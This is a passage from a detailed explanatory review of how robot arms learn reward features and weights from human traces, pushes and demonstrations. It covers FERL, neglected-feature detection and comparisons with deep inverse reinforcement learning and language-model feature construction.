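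Testing all the features together avoids this, but each added feature reduces the number of gentler pushes available for comparison. Once an arm with seven joints has seven independent features, the actual push is usually the only one nearby that produces exactly those changes. It is then also the gentlest, so the confidence has no upper limit, whatever the person meant. More generally, Bobu and colleagues point out that the more a set of features can express, the more likely it is that some combination of them explains any single input. They consider this a fundamental limit on detecting missing features.

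The robot can also overlook a missing feature because it changes together with a known one. Suppose a lamp hangs above the table, and the owner pushes the arm straight down to keep the cup away from it. Height fully explains this push, so the robot never asks about the lamp and learns to carry the cup low everywhere. A later sideways push away from the lamp could reveal the mistake, because height doesn't explain that push.

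The main remedy is varied input. In the version for demonstrations, every demonstration updates the same probabilities, so evidence accumulates. That is why the robot ended up with low confidence after the twelve demonstrations about people's bodies, even though some of them pointed to the laptop. FERL evaluates each push separately, so several slightly odd pushes don't together trigger a request for traces.

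### When the feature exists but the object has moved

Even when low confidence reflects a real problem, the robot may not need a new feature. Suppose it learned a laptop feature from traces around a laptop that never moved, so the network tied the feature to that spot. The owner then moves the laptop and pushes the arm away from it. None of the robot's existing features explains the push, so FERL would ask the owner to teach the laptop feature again. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the robot's list of features would keep growing this way, which can lead to spurious correlations.

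Before asking for traces, the robot runs an additional check, for which it needs to know which object moved and how far. It shifts both the planned path and the pushed path back to where the object used to be, and repeats the confidence test there for each feature. If a feature now explains the push, it belongs to the object that moved, and the robot moves the feature along with the object. If none does, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and asks the person to teach it.

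Lourenço and colleagues show this on a simulated arm with a laptop and a vase. Near the laptop's new position, both features totaled zero on both paths. After the shift, the laptop feature fell from 20.13 on the planned path to 18.6 on the pushed path, while the vase feature stayed at zero. Leaving the vase feature unchanged requires no push, so that feature explained none of the push. For the laptop feature, the push requiring the least effort matched the actual push. The robot therefore linked this feature to the laptop and moved the feature to the laptop's new position.

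This example shows that the idea can work, but there are no error rates or user studies to show how often it does. The check also assumes that each push concerns one feature, and someone must tune its threshold beforehand. It doesn't cover features that are wrong because the original traces were poor. The relational model of Ngui and colleagues should rarely need the check, since its features move with the objects.

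### When the demonstrations neglect a feature

A robot can also have the right feature and still not know how much it matters. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and carries it past a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the distance or was too busy to control it. In the paper's model, each feature has a weight θᵢ and a value βᵢ for how carefully the person attends to it, and the demonstrations depend only on the product of the two. If βᵢ is close to zero, any weight fits the demonstrations equally well.

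The robot detects a neglected feature by checking whether its total varies a lot from one demonstration to the next. What counts as a lot depends on the feature and the scene, so Merker and colleagues simulate people who do and don't attend to each feature and record the variation in both cases. The robot compares the real demonstrations with these records and picks the most probable set of neglected features. Features that don't matter also vary, so a language model removes the ones that seem irrelevant to the task beforehand. The robot then names the features it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that focus on them. When it learns the weights, it relies mainly on the new demonstrations for the neglected features and on the old ones for the rest.

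In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, and it could ask for up to five more. When the initial demonstrations neglected one feature, asking about the feature the robot detected as neglected recovered the reward better than asking about random ones. When they neglected two, this still worked better than asking at random, but how much better depended on which two.

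Merker and colleagues also had twelve people teach a real Franka arm. The robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, after showing the path it would take, or after naming the neglected feature. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards. The other two conditions made it worse, by 0.018 and 0.016.

But much of this gain came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without this weighting, the demonstrations that followed a named feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used the weighting, they no longer differed significantly. Knowing which feature a demonstration is about clearly helps the robot learn from it, but naming the feature may not lead people to give better demonstrations.

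*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026), a follow-up, replaces the extra demonstrations with questions. The robot shows two trajectories and the person picks the better one. Before asking, the robot keeps what it has learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. It is then uncertain mainly about the neglected features, so the most informative questions are about those.

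In simulation, this gave a reward 13.0 per cent higher than standard preference learning after five questions, averaged over 20 combinations of scenes and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions. In a study with twelve people, both the adjusted starting estimates and an explanation naming the neglected feature significantly improved the reward after ten questions, and each helped more when combined with the other. The explanation also reduced participants' reported workload.

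In the simulations with one neglected feature, however, the reward peaked after a few explained questions and then declined. The simulated person considered only the named feature, so the answers contained no information about how to balance it against the others.

Neither user study tested whether the robot can detect neglected features in real people's demonstrations, because the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis in both. When the robot in the October simulations wrongly flagged a well-demonstrated feature, it discarded a good estimate and performed worse until the answers had replaced that estimate.

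Both methods also assume the robot already has a list of candidate features, and they can measure variation only in those. If the owner cares about a vase that isn't on the list, the robot cannot ask about it. It might even ask about the laptop instead, since steering around the vase could make the distance from the laptop vary between demonstrations.

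## How is the learned feature added to the reward?

Once the network has learned a laptop feature from the traces, the robot can measure how close the cup is to the laptop. It still has to learn whether closeness is good or bad, and how much it matters compared with height. In the online version of FERL, the robot learns this from the push that led it to request traces. In the offline version, where it starts with no features, it learns this from demonstrations.

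### Returning to the push

Bobu and colleagues have the robot record each push and pause the task if its features explain the push too poorly. The owner then gives the traces, and the robot trains the new feature. After that, it continues as follows:

1. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of 0.
2. It uses the recorded push to work out which path the owner probably wanted.
3. It compares the feature totals of that path with those of the planned path and updates the weights.
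4. It plans a new path with the updated weights.
5. The arm goes back to where it was before the teaching, since giving traces moved it, and follows the new path.

Starting the learned feature's weight at 0 leaves the reward unchanged until the robot has used the person's push, and any other starting value would be a guess.

### From a push to a path

A push happens at one moment, but feature totals are sums over a whole path. The robot therefore deforms the planned path τ into a corrected path τ_H, using a formula from the 2017 work of Bajcsy and colleagues:

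$$\tau_H = \tau + \mu A^{-1}\tilde a_H$$

Here τ is a list of arm positions, or waypoints. The list ã_H contains the push at the moment it happened and zeros everywhere else. The number μ sets how far a push of a given strength moves the path, and the matrix A sets how the shift spreads to neighbouring waypoints.

Losey and colleagues use a matrix A that ties each waypoint to the ones before and after it. If A were the identity matrix, only the pushed waypoint would move, and the arm would have to jump there and back. Suppose a straight path has five waypoints between a fixed start and a fixed goal, and the owner pushes at the middle one. The simplest matrix that ties neighbouring waypoints together has 2 on the diagonal and −1 beside it. With this matrix, if the middle waypoint moves 15 centimetres, its neighbours move 10 and the next ones 5, so the path forms a sharp peak. FERL uses a matrix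 based on acceleration, which rounds off the peak.

The deformation moves waypoints but keeps their timing, so the robot can't learn from a push that it should slow down. Bajcsy and colleagues note that learning preferences about timing would require a different way of inferring the intended path.

Losey and colleagues compared learning weights with only following the deformed path, in a two-dimensional simulation where a person wanted the robot to avoid a laptop. The robot that learned weights avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. The robot that only deformed its path needed more corrections and more effort from the person, because each push changed the path only locally.

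### Updating the weights

To update the weights, the robot takes the change in feature totals from the planned path to the corrected one, multiplies it by a learning rate α, and subtracts the result:

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\left(\Phi(\tau_H) - \Phi(\tau)\right)$$

In this formula, the robot keeps the weighted sum of features low, so it avoids high values of any feature with a positive weight. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the table feature, which measures height, already has a weight of 1.

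| | Table | Laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Total on the planned path | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Total on the corrected path | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Change | +0.5 | −5.0 |
| Weight before the update | 1.0 | 0 |
| Weight after updating both features | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Weight after updating only the larger change | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The laptop weight rises to 0 − 0.1 × (1.0 − 6.0) = 0.5. Before the update, the planned path had a cost of 4.0 and the corrected path 4.5, so the robot chose the planned path, which crosses the laptop. With the table weight left at 1, the costs are now 7.0 and 5.0, so the robot chooses the corrected path.

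The owner could also stop the robot and demonstrate the task. The robot would then use the same formula, with the demonstration in place of the deformed path.

### Why the formula subtracts

The minus sign is easy to misread because the 2022 article calls the weighted sum a reward. The article also describes the update as a step in the direction of the feature change, although the formula steps in the opposite direction. If the robot maximised the sum, a laptop weight of 0.5 would make it steer towards the laptop.

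Bajcsy and colleagues add the change instead of subtracting it, because their robot chooses the path with the highest weighted sum. In the example, this gives a laptop weight of −0.5, which contributes −3.0 to the planned path and −0.5 to the corrected one, so the robot again prefers the corrected path. Each formula is correct if the planner uses the same sign convention.

Other details confirm that FERL's sum is a cost. In the experiments, features the robot should avoid had true weights of 10, and the article notes that all the rewards were negative. The 2020 paper by Bobu and colleagues, on which FERL's confidence test is based, defines the sum as a cost from the start. The 2017 paper maximises the sum in its derivation but treats it as a cost in its user study.

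### Updating only the feature that changed most

The owner meant to move the cup away from the laptop, but the push also raised the cup a little. Updating both weights would lower the table weight to 0.95 and teach the robot that height matters slightly less. FERL avoids this by changing only the weight of the feature whose total changed most, here the laptop feature. This rule comes from *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), by Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey and others.

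Losey and colleagues derive the rule from the ideal push a person would make to change a single weight. That push would change the feature totals in the same direction as a small change in the weight would. Comparing the actual push with the ideal one for each feature takes too long during a task, so they assume that changing a weight mainly affects the total of its own feature. The robot then only has to find the feature whose total changed most.

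A simulated person who tended to pull the robot's arm too close by accident had to correct the robot at 5.24 time steps on average when it updated all the weights, but at only 3.56 when it updated one at a time. With a simulated person who made no mistakes, the two versions did equally well.

The results with real people were more mixed. Twelve participants corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high and, in one of the two tasks, also at the wrong angle. In both tasks, the rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction than updating every weight did. When both weights were wrong, it also gave better final weights. When only the table weight was wrong, the cup's final angle was closer to the ideal, but its height was farther from it.

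That last case resembles FERL's, since a robot that has just learned a feature may have only one wrong weight. The rule protects the old weights, but the robot may learn the new one less accurately, possibly because the robot in the study learned nothing about height whenever the cup's angle changed more than the height did.

Bobu and colleagues state that, after the teaching, the new feature changes most. The formula doesn't guarantee this. If the owner's push also lowered the arm a lot, the rule could update the table weight and leave the laptop weight at 0, and the new path might cross the laptop again.

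### Why one push fixes the sign but not the size

Bajcsy and colleagues derive the update from the noisily rational model. They approximate the model's integral over all paths by looking only near the planned path, and they assume that the true weights are probably close to the robot's starting weights θ₀. Written for costs, the robot then looks for the weights that maximise

$$\theta \cdot \left(\Phi(\tau) - \Phi(\tau_H)\right) - \frac{\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2}{2\alpha}$$

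The first term measures how much better the corrected path scores than the planned one. The second penalises weights that are far from their starting values. For the laptop weight θ, the two terms add up to 5θ − 5θ², which is highest at θ = 0.5.

Without the second term, the expression would be 5θ, which keeps growing with θ. The push shows that the laptop weight should be positive, but the robot's starting assumption determines how large it becomes. The learning rate is the variance of that assumption, so it reflects how far from θ₀ the robot expects the true weights to be. Doubling it to 0.2 would double the laptop weight to 1.0 for the same push.

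In the example, any laptop weight above 0.1 gives the corrected path a higher reward than the planned one. The push is therefore evidence against smaller weights, but it doesn't distinguish 0.2 from 20. The difference affects later paths, because with a weight of 0.2 the robot will cross the edge of the laptop rather than lift the cup slightly, while with a weight of 20 it will make a large detour.

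A harder push deforms the path more and raises the laptop weight more. But the laptop total cannot fall below 0, so one push can add at most 0.1 × 6.0 = 0.6 to the laptop weight. If the table weight were 10 instead of 1, the laptop weight would have to exceed 1 before the robot preferred the corrected path, so the owner would have to push again.

The duration of the push may also matter, because FERL updates the weight using the whole recording. If it applies the formula to every measurement, pushing the arm for twice as long moves the weight about twice as far.

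Further pushes narrow down the size of the weight. It rises if the robot still passes too close and the owner pushes it away, and falls if the robot detours too widely and the owner pushes it back. The formula treats these pushes as separate evidence, whereas *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) proposes learning from the ordered sequence, because corrections can depend on each other.

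The robot's path depends only on the ratio between the weights, since doubling all of them leaves the best path the same. The robot therefore only needs to learn from the owner's pushes how much the laptop matters relative to height.

### Teaching a whole reward offline

In the offline version, the person teaches every feature with traces before the robot starts the task. A designer might do this before delivering a robot, or an owner might reset one and teach it again. The person then gives a few demonstrations, and the robot fits the weights of all the features at once. Bobu and colleagues used as many demonstrations as the reward had features, which ranged from one to three.

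The robot fits the weights by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Written for costs, with β set to 1, the probability of a demonstration is

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{-\theta \cdot \Phi(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \int e^{-\theta \cdot \Phi(\bar\tau)}\, d\bar\tau$$

If the demonstrations have average feature totals Φ̄_D, their average log-probability is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\theta \cdot \bar\Phi_D - \log Z(\theta)$$

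The robot needs the gradient of this expression, which gives the direction in which the weights should move. The first term contributes −Φ̄_D. The second contributes

$$-\frac{\nabla Z}{Z} = \int \Phi(\bar\tau)\, \frac{e^{-\theta \cdot \Phi(\bar\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}\, d\bar\tau = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\Phi]$$

This is the average of the feature totals over all paths, weighted by their probability under the current weights. The gradient is therefore the difference between the expected and the demonstrated totals, and the robot takes steps along it:

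$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_\theta[\Phi] - \bar\Phi_D\right)$$

If the expected laptop total under the model is 6 and the demonstrations average 1, the laptop weight rises. The update uses the same formula as for a push, but the demonstrations replace the corrected path and the model's expectation replaces the planned path. The article writes the gradient for a reward, which swaps the two terms, and then subtracts it, so the step is the same.

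The robot estimates the expectation from sampled paths. In general, it must correct each sample for how likely it was to draw that path. Like Chelsea Finn and others in earlier work, Bobu and colleagues sample paths in proportion to their probability under the current weights, so the corrections are equal and the estimate is a plain average over the samples.

The implementation simplifies this further by using a planner to compute one optimal path for each demonstration, with the same start and goal. The robot averages the feature totals of these paths, updates the weights and plans again. It starts from random weights and does this 50 times with a learning rate of 1.0.

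However, using an optimal path in place of random samples can bias the weights. Suppose the owner's slightly clumsy demonstrations have an average laptop total of 1.0, while the best path under suitable weights has a total of 0.2. The update then lowers the laptop weight by 0.8, as if the owner cared less about the laptop. Random samples would include clumsy paths too, so the expected total would be higher and the weight would fall less or not at all.

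### Why the features need a common scale

Without FERL's rescaling, the laptop feature might run from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1. The totals in the example would be 60 and 10, and the push would raise the weight to 5 instead of 0.5. The laptop would then add 5 × 60 = 300 to the cost of the planned path instead of 3, which is a hundred times as much because the weight and the total are each ten times as large.

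The scale also affects which weight the robot updates. If the table feature were measured in centimetres and the laptop feature in metres, a small change in height would produce a larger number than the detour around the laptop. Losey and colleagues avoid this by normalising their features to have the same sensitivity.

FERL's rescaling equalises the range of the features, but not how much each one changes for a given movement. The laptop feature goes from 1 to 0 over 30 centimetres, so moving the hand 3 centimetres changes it by 0.1. If the traces for the table feature start a metre above the table, the same movement changes that feature by only 0.03. The rule of updating the feature that changes most therefore tends to favour features that act over short distances. The person's choice of traces also matters, since starting the table traces at half a metre would double that feature's sensitivity.

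### When a new feature overlaps an old one

Suppose the robot already has a feature for distance from people, and the owner is sitting right behind the laptop. A push away from the laptop is also a push away from the owner. If the laptop total falls by 5.0 and the person total by 4.8, updating both would raise the weights by 0.5 and 0.48, and the robot would penalise nearly the same thing twice. Updating only the weight of the feature whose total changed more prevents this. But if the person total fell by 5.2, the robot would attribute the whole push to the person feature and leave the laptop weight at 0.

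Such close calls should be rare, because the robot is less likely to ask for traces when a known feature already helps explain the push.

Duplicate features cause a different problem. Lourenço and colleagues warn about the case where the owner moves the laptop and teaches its feature again. The old copy keeps its weight, so the robot continues to avoid the spot where the laptop used to be.

Adding a feature also doesn't correct weights that the robot learned by mistake. If earlier pushes about the laptop passed the confidence test and taught the robot to carry the cup low, the owner has to correct the height separately, because FERL returns only to the latest push after adding the laptop feature.

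In the offline version, overlapping features make the weights ambiguous. If two features have the same totals on every path the robot compares, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same costs as weights of 1 and 0. The robot finds out which weights are right only when the features' totals differ, for example when the owner leaves the room and the laptop stays on the table.

FERL doesn't check a new feature before using it. Bobu and colleagues suggest two checks for future work. The robot could repeat the confidence test with the new feature included, to see whether it can now explain the push. It could also show the person a map of the feature, or some paths that result from it, and let them accept or reject the feature.

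## Do separately taught features give better rewards than the alternatives?

Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a neural network that learned rewards directly from demonstrations, and FERL did better on five of six tasks. Mehta and Losey later compared FERL with their own newer method, which also learns without separate features, and their method did better whenever a feature was missing.

### The comparison with deep inverse reinforcement learning

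In the online tests, the robot arm already had two features and lacked a third. One of the two was always keeping the cup upright, which had a true weight of 0, so a good method had to learn to ignore it. The other known feature and the missing one both had a true weight of 10. The missing feature was the laptop in one task, the table in another and the distance from a person in the last.

FERL learned the missing feature from traces and its weight from pushes. The baseline used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to train a network of about 20,000 parameters on demonstrations. The network took the 27 position numbers as input and received the two known features at its last layer, so it only had to learn the missing one.

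In the offline tests, the robot started with no features. The true reward depended on the table feature alone, on table and laptop equally, or on table, laptop and person equally. FERL learned each feature from traces, then used one demonstration per feature to set the weights. The baseline had to learn everything from demonstrations.

Bobu and colleagues gave all the traces and demonstrations themselves. They varied where the demonstrations started and ended, and made some about a single feature and others about a combination. The table shows the most data each method received, with state counts calculated from the average lengths.

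| Test | Baseline | FERL |
|---|---|---|
| Online, one feature missing | 10 demonstrations (610 states) | 10 traces (310 states), plus pushes |
| Offline, one feature | 10 demonstrations (640 states) | 10 traces and 1 demonstration (374 states) |
| Offline, two features | 20 demonstrations (1,280 states) | 20 traces and 2 demonstrations (748 states) |
| Offline, three features | 30 demonstrations (1,920 states) | 30 traces and 3 demonstrations (1,122 states) |

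The online figures use the journal article's averages of 61 states per demonstration and 31 per trace. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* seems to report the same experiment, since the test statistics are identical, but it gives 39 states per trace. At that average, ten traces would have 390 states, still well below the 610 in ten demonstrations.

### Three ways to score a learned reward

Reward error measures how far the learned reward is from the true one across the workspace. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state's reward, doesn't change which of two equally long paths is better. Bobu and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 1 over 10,000 test states before calculating the mean squared error.

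This rescaling makes the measure sensitive to extreme values. Suppose the true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a network predicts them all correctly except in one tiny corner of the workspace, where it returns −1. Rescaling then squeezes the correct values into the range from 0.5 to 1. The mean squared error becomes 0.083, the same as if the network had predicted 0.5 everywhere, even though it ranks almost all the states correctly.

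The quality of planned trajectories is closer to what a user would notice. For 100 random pairs of start and goal, the robot planned the best path under the learned reward. Bobu and colleagues scored each path with the true reward and divided its score by that of the best path under the true reward. All the rewards were negative, so a ratio of 1 is perfect and higher ratios are worse. For example, a path that scores −50 where the best possible path scores −40 has a ratio of 1.25.

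For the last measure, they took 100 paths that were best under the true reward and calculated their probability under the noisily rational model with the learned reward. They fitted β separately for each reward, so that a difference in scale would not count against either method. To approximate the integral in this probability, they sampled 100 alternative paths for each start and goal by planning for random combinations of features. They concede that this sampling has no theoretical justification, but report that it works well in practice. The conference paper includes only the other two measures.

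### What the tests found

| True reward | Reward error | Planned trajectories | Probability of good trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, all three tasks | Lower with FERL | Better with FERL | Higher with FERL |
| Offline, one feature | Baseline also does well with enough demonstrations | Equally good | About equal |
| Offline, two or three features | Lower with FERL | Better with FERL | Higher with FERL |

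Online, FERL had a lower reward error than the baseline at every amount of data (F(1, 595) = 336, p < 0.0001). Its error fell steadily as the experimenters added traces, but the baseline's didn't fall steadily as they added demonstrations. The baseline's error also varied more from one training set to another (p = 0.025), although that test used only six numbers, one for each method and task.

FERL's planned trajectories were also better, but less clearly so (F(1, 596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001). These figures imply that the choice of method explains about 36 per cent of the variation in reward error that remains after accounting for the task and the amount of data, but only 2.5 per cent of the variation in trajectory quality within tasks. Some of that gap arises because random starts and goals differ a lot in difficulty. A planner also needs much less than a reward that is accurate everywhere,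 since a poor laptop feature does no harm if the path goes nowhere near the laptop.

The trajectory test also seems to have used only one trained reward per method for each task, since its degrees of freedom fit 600 trajectories, or 100 for each method on each task. If so, the test shows that FERL's three rewards beat the baseline's three, but not how often a reward learned from new traces would beat one learned from new demonstrations.

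Offline, FERL again had lower reward error (F(1, 535) = 149, p < 0.0001). Trajectory quality did not differ significantly across the three tasks combined. Bobu and colleagues suspected that the one-feature task was obscuring an effect, so they repeated the analysis without it and found one (F(1, 397) = 5.75). They report a p-value of 0.0097, but this F value corresponds to about 0.017. They ran this second analysis only after the first found no significant difference, although they had expected from the start that the baseline would handle a single simple feature. The evidence that FERL plans better trajectories is therefore much weaker offline than online.

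### Was the comparison fair?

The baseline was helped by more states, carefully planned demonstrations and, in the online setting, the same known features as FERL. Bobu and colleagues also tested a simpler version, a weighted sum of up to ten random features, and it did worse than the deep network they chose.

However, counting states is a poor way to compare the two kinds of input. A trace of 31 states gives the robot 465 comparisons, all about one feature, while a demonstration of 61 states gives the baseline roughly one, between the demonstrated path and the path the robot would currently plan. The number of states also doesn't measure the teacher's effort. A demonstration takes longer to perform, but a teacher has to think about which traces to give, and Bobu and colleagues did not compare teaching times.

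The true rewards also suited FERL, because each was a weighted sum of features that the robot either had or was about to learn, and that is the form of reward FERL fits. Once it had the features, it had at most three weights to learn. None of the tests included a reward in which the effect of one feature depends on another, as when the owner wants the robot to avoid the laptop only when the cup is full. A network that receives a laptop feature and a fullness feature as inputs can express that, but a weighted sum of the two can't. The tests also left out "between objects", the feature that was hardest for FERL to learn.

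Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline might become more stable with more demonstrations, although giving them would take the person more work. Their results therefore support FERL when a teacher can give about ten examples per feature, but don't show how the methods would compare if the teacher gave a hundred.

### Why teaching features first might help

Bobu and colleagues give three reasons why traces might lead to better rewards than demonstrations alone. In the conference paper, they present these only as possible explanations, and the experiments don't test any of them separately.

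One reason is that traces teach what matters separately from how much it matters, whereas a demonstration has to convey both at once. The offline results fit this: the baseline did about as well when the reward had one feature, and so no trade-offs, but did worse when there were two or three. On the harder tasks, maps of its rewards showed roughly where the laptop or the person was, but with the wrong balance between the features. However, the only feature in the easy task was height above the table, which is also the simplest to learn. A task with only the laptop feature would show whether the baseline has trouble with trade-offs or just with harder features.

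Traces also cover states that good trajectories avoid, such as the space right above the keyboard. This would explain why FERL's lead was clearer in reward error, which covers the whole workspace, than in planned trajectories. The baseline saw some bad states because the experimenters started several demonstrations above the laptop, but it could learn little from those starting states. Training compares each demonstration with a planned path from the same start, so the starting state adds the same amount to both and cancels out, and the network can learn only from how the paths differ afterward.

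The remaining reason is that a trace gives the order of all its states, while a demonstration gives evidence only about the total reward of a path. FERL's error did fall as traces were added, and the baseline's did not fall with more demonstrations, but the other two reasons would also explain this. Training FERL on only the first and last state of each trace could test this reason separately. If its features hardly got worse, the order of the states in between would not be what makes traces useful.

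The baseline with random features also used a weighted sum, but it did worse than the deep network. A simple reward is therefore not enough to produce FERL's advantage, and the features in it have to be good. Testing a deep network that learns from traces and demonstrations together, without building separate features, would show whether FERL benefits from the information in the traces or from learning the reward in two steps.

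### A method without features that beat FERL

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey train networks that map states directly to rewards, as deep inverse reinforcement learning does, but they get more training comparisons from each piece of human feedback. After a demonstration, the robot generates slightly distorted copies of it and trains the networks to score the original higher. After a correction, the networks learn to score the corrected stretch of the path higher than both the robot's original stretch and distorted copies of the correction. If the robot already has some features, the networks receive them as extra inputs.

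Mehta and Losey predicted that this method would beat FERL when features were missing and match it when none were. They tested both predictions on a real six-joint UR10 arm, using ten simulated teachers with access to the true reward. In each task, the robot had to reach a goal while either staying close to the table, avoiding the space above a laptop, or keeping a cup upright. Each reward had two features, one for the distance to the goal and one for the task's other requirement.

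Every method received one demonstration and 19 corrections. FERL also received ten traces for each missing feature, so it had 30 inputs when one feature was missing and 40 when both were. The measure was regret, the difference in true reward between the ideal trajectory and the one the robot had learned. Mehta and Losey plot the regret as curves, and the table gives the results of their statistical tests after the last input.

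| Features the robot had | Table | Laptop | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | No significant difference | FERL better | FERL better |
| Only distance to the goal | Method without features better | Method without features better | Method without features better |
| Neither | Method without features better | Method without features better | Method without features better |

All the differences were significant at the 0.05 level. In the 2022 version of the experiment, FERL's traces were part of the same 20 inputs, with four traces for each missing feature. The results were almost the same, except that the two methods did not differ significantly on the table task when one feature was missing (p = 0.278). Giving FERL ten extra traces per feature in the 2024 version did not change the overall result, so a shortage of traces is unlikely to fully explain it.

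In the top row of the table, FERL already has the true features and has nothing to learn from traces. Its weighted sum did as well as the more flexible networks or better there, so the form of the reward was not the problem. When features were missing, either the learned features were poor or the robot gave them the wrong weights. Mehta and Losey report only the regret, not the error of the learned features, so it is hard to tell which.

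A defender of traces could point out that Bobu and colleagues planned their traces to cover the workspace, whereas Mehta and Losey give the number of traces but don't describe how the simulated teachers spread them out. FERL's networks may also have learned worse features if they received positions and orientations together.

Learning the distance to the goal is also an unusual task for FERL. In the tests by Bobu and colleagues, the planner already knew where each path should end. To teach this feature with default traces, the teacher has to start each trace as far from the goal as the arm can get. But this objection applies only to the cases where both features were missing, and FERL also lost when it already had the distance to the goal.

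The most important difference may be what the two groups measured. Regret measures how well the robot does the task it has been taught, and 19 corrections give a flexible network many chances to get that path right. Bobu and colleagues tested rewards on random starts and goals and on states all over the workspace, and a method with low regret on the taught task could still do badly on those tests. The simulated teachers also gave corrections that optimised the true reward, which real people pushing a heavy arm can't do reliably.

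These objections don't address one weakness of FERL, which is that later corrections change only a learned feature's weight, so any error in the feature itself remains. Mehta and Losey's networks can keep changing with every correction. They also accept features as extra inputs, so the two approaches could be combined. A feature learned from traces could give the networks a good start, and corrections could then make up for its errors.

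Tests with real people have not settled the question either. In a study by Mehta and Losey, 15 participants each taught a Franka arm using four methods, with six inputs per method. The method without features had lower regret than the other three when the task was to stay away from the user, and lower regret than two of them on the other tasks. The study did not include FERL, so the evidence that this method outperforms FERL comes only from simulated teachers.

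The two groups' results are compatible. Bobu and colleagues showed that FERL outperforms one method that learns from raw state using a small number of demonstrations. Mehta and Losey showed that a better method of learning from raw state, which uses corrections as well as a demonstration, can outperform FERL. Each group designed the experiments in which its own method did better, and neither compared all three methods on the same tasks.

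### Features from demonstrations or from a language model

Features can also be built from demonstrations instead of traces. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) does this by combining relevant components from a large hand-written set. In a driving task, for example, the algorithm could combine "in the right lane" with "at high speed" to capture a rule against speeding in that lane.

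They tested this on a stretch of simulated highway that was not in the training data. One of the expert drivers they imitated obeyed the law and had an average speed of 2.41 on a scale of discrete speeds. Their method averaged 2.31 and predicted the wrong action 22.9 per cent of the time. A method that used the components without combining them averaged 1.07 and was wrong 27.0 per cent of the time. Another method, which built new features without discarding irrelevant ones, did no better (1.07 and 27.2 per cent). As with FERL, a reward made from a few relevant features worked better than one made from many.

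Levine and colleagues point out that the constructed features can also transfer to any new environment where the components are defined. But Bobu and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for their robot, partly because it works with discrete states, and they did not test it.

A language model can now do much of the engineer's work. *ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2025) gives a vision-language model the code for a simulated environment, a description of the task and images of a demonstration. The model writes the features as Python code, and inverse reinforcement learning sets their weights. After the robot learns the task, the program compares the feature totals of the robot's behaviour with those of the demonstrations, and the model uses the differences to revise its features.

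Chen and colleagues tested this on nine simulated tasks, using features from GPT-4o and five demonstrations per task from trained control programs rather than people. Inverse reinforcement learning without these features failed on most tasks. When a four-legged robot had to run, for example, it scored 0.88 without the features and 8.49 with them. These results support the general case for finding features before learning weights, and they come from a group that had no part in FERL.

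The method also beat EUREKA, an earlier system in which a language model writes the whole reward, on eight of the nine tasks and by 42.3 per cent on average. The scores are the best of three runs, and the average counts one task as a 100 per cent improvement because EUREKA never produced working code for it. The method probably did better because language models are better at naming relevant quantities than at deciding how much weight to give each one. In the first round, about 80 per cent of the feature code ran without errors, compared with less than half of EUREKA's reward code.

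Chen and colleagues also discuss a 2024 method closer to FERL, in which Peng, Bobu and others combine features written by a language model with inverse reinforcement learning. The robot starts with all but one or two of the true features, much like the robot in FERL's online tests. According to Chen and colleagues, however, Peng and colleagues applied the method only to simple tasks of fewer than five steps.

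None of these studies compares its features with ones learned from traces. A laptop feature would probably be easier to get from a language model than from traces, since the model could write the distance formula in one line if the robot has the laptop's position. But the formula needs a radius, and the model has no information about whether a particular owner wants 30 centimetres or 50. A person shows that distance by where they end a trace. A fair test would therefore need both features that are easy to name and features whose exact shape depends on the person.

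## Can people who did not design the method teach features?

Almost all the traces in the experiments so far came from simulated teachers or from researchers testing their own methods. But FERL is meant for people like the laptop's owner, who has never read a paper about it. Bobu and colleagues collected feature traces from twelve such people, in what seems to be the only published study of its kind. The participants taught three features fairly well. Their features improved the reward when the robot was missing one feature, but gave no reliable advantage when participants had taught all three.

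### A simulated arm and a mouse

The team had planned to use the real JACO arm, but the pandemic ruled out in-person sessions, so participants dragged a simulated copy of the arm with a mouse and clicked buttons to record, save or discard each trace. All twelve participants came from the campus community and had a technical background. Eleven were men, and all were aged 18 to 30.

Participants first received an instruction video and a manual with examples of good and bad traces. In a 10-minute practice phase, they then saw a three-dimensional map of a practice feature and gave ten traces to teach it. The experimenters showed them what the robot had learned, explained how their traces could have been better and offered them another try. Everyone declined and went on to the real tasks.

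In the main phase, each participant gave ten traces for each of three features: the table, the laptop and the distance from a person. They saw no results until they had finished all three.

The practice feature was the horizontal distance from a person, up to 0.3 metres. The laptop feature was the same function centred on a laptop, so participants had just practised it with feedback. The study shows how well people teach features that resemble a worked example. It didn't include the cup's orientation or the space between two objects, which need different kinds of traces.

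### How close did they come to the experts?

The researchers themselves served as the experts. For each feature, they gave 20 traces in the same simulator and drew 12 sets of ten from them. They used 12 untrained networks per feature as a baseline, which made 36 features of each kind. Bobu and colleagues show the average errors as bars without numerical values, but they report the statistical tests.

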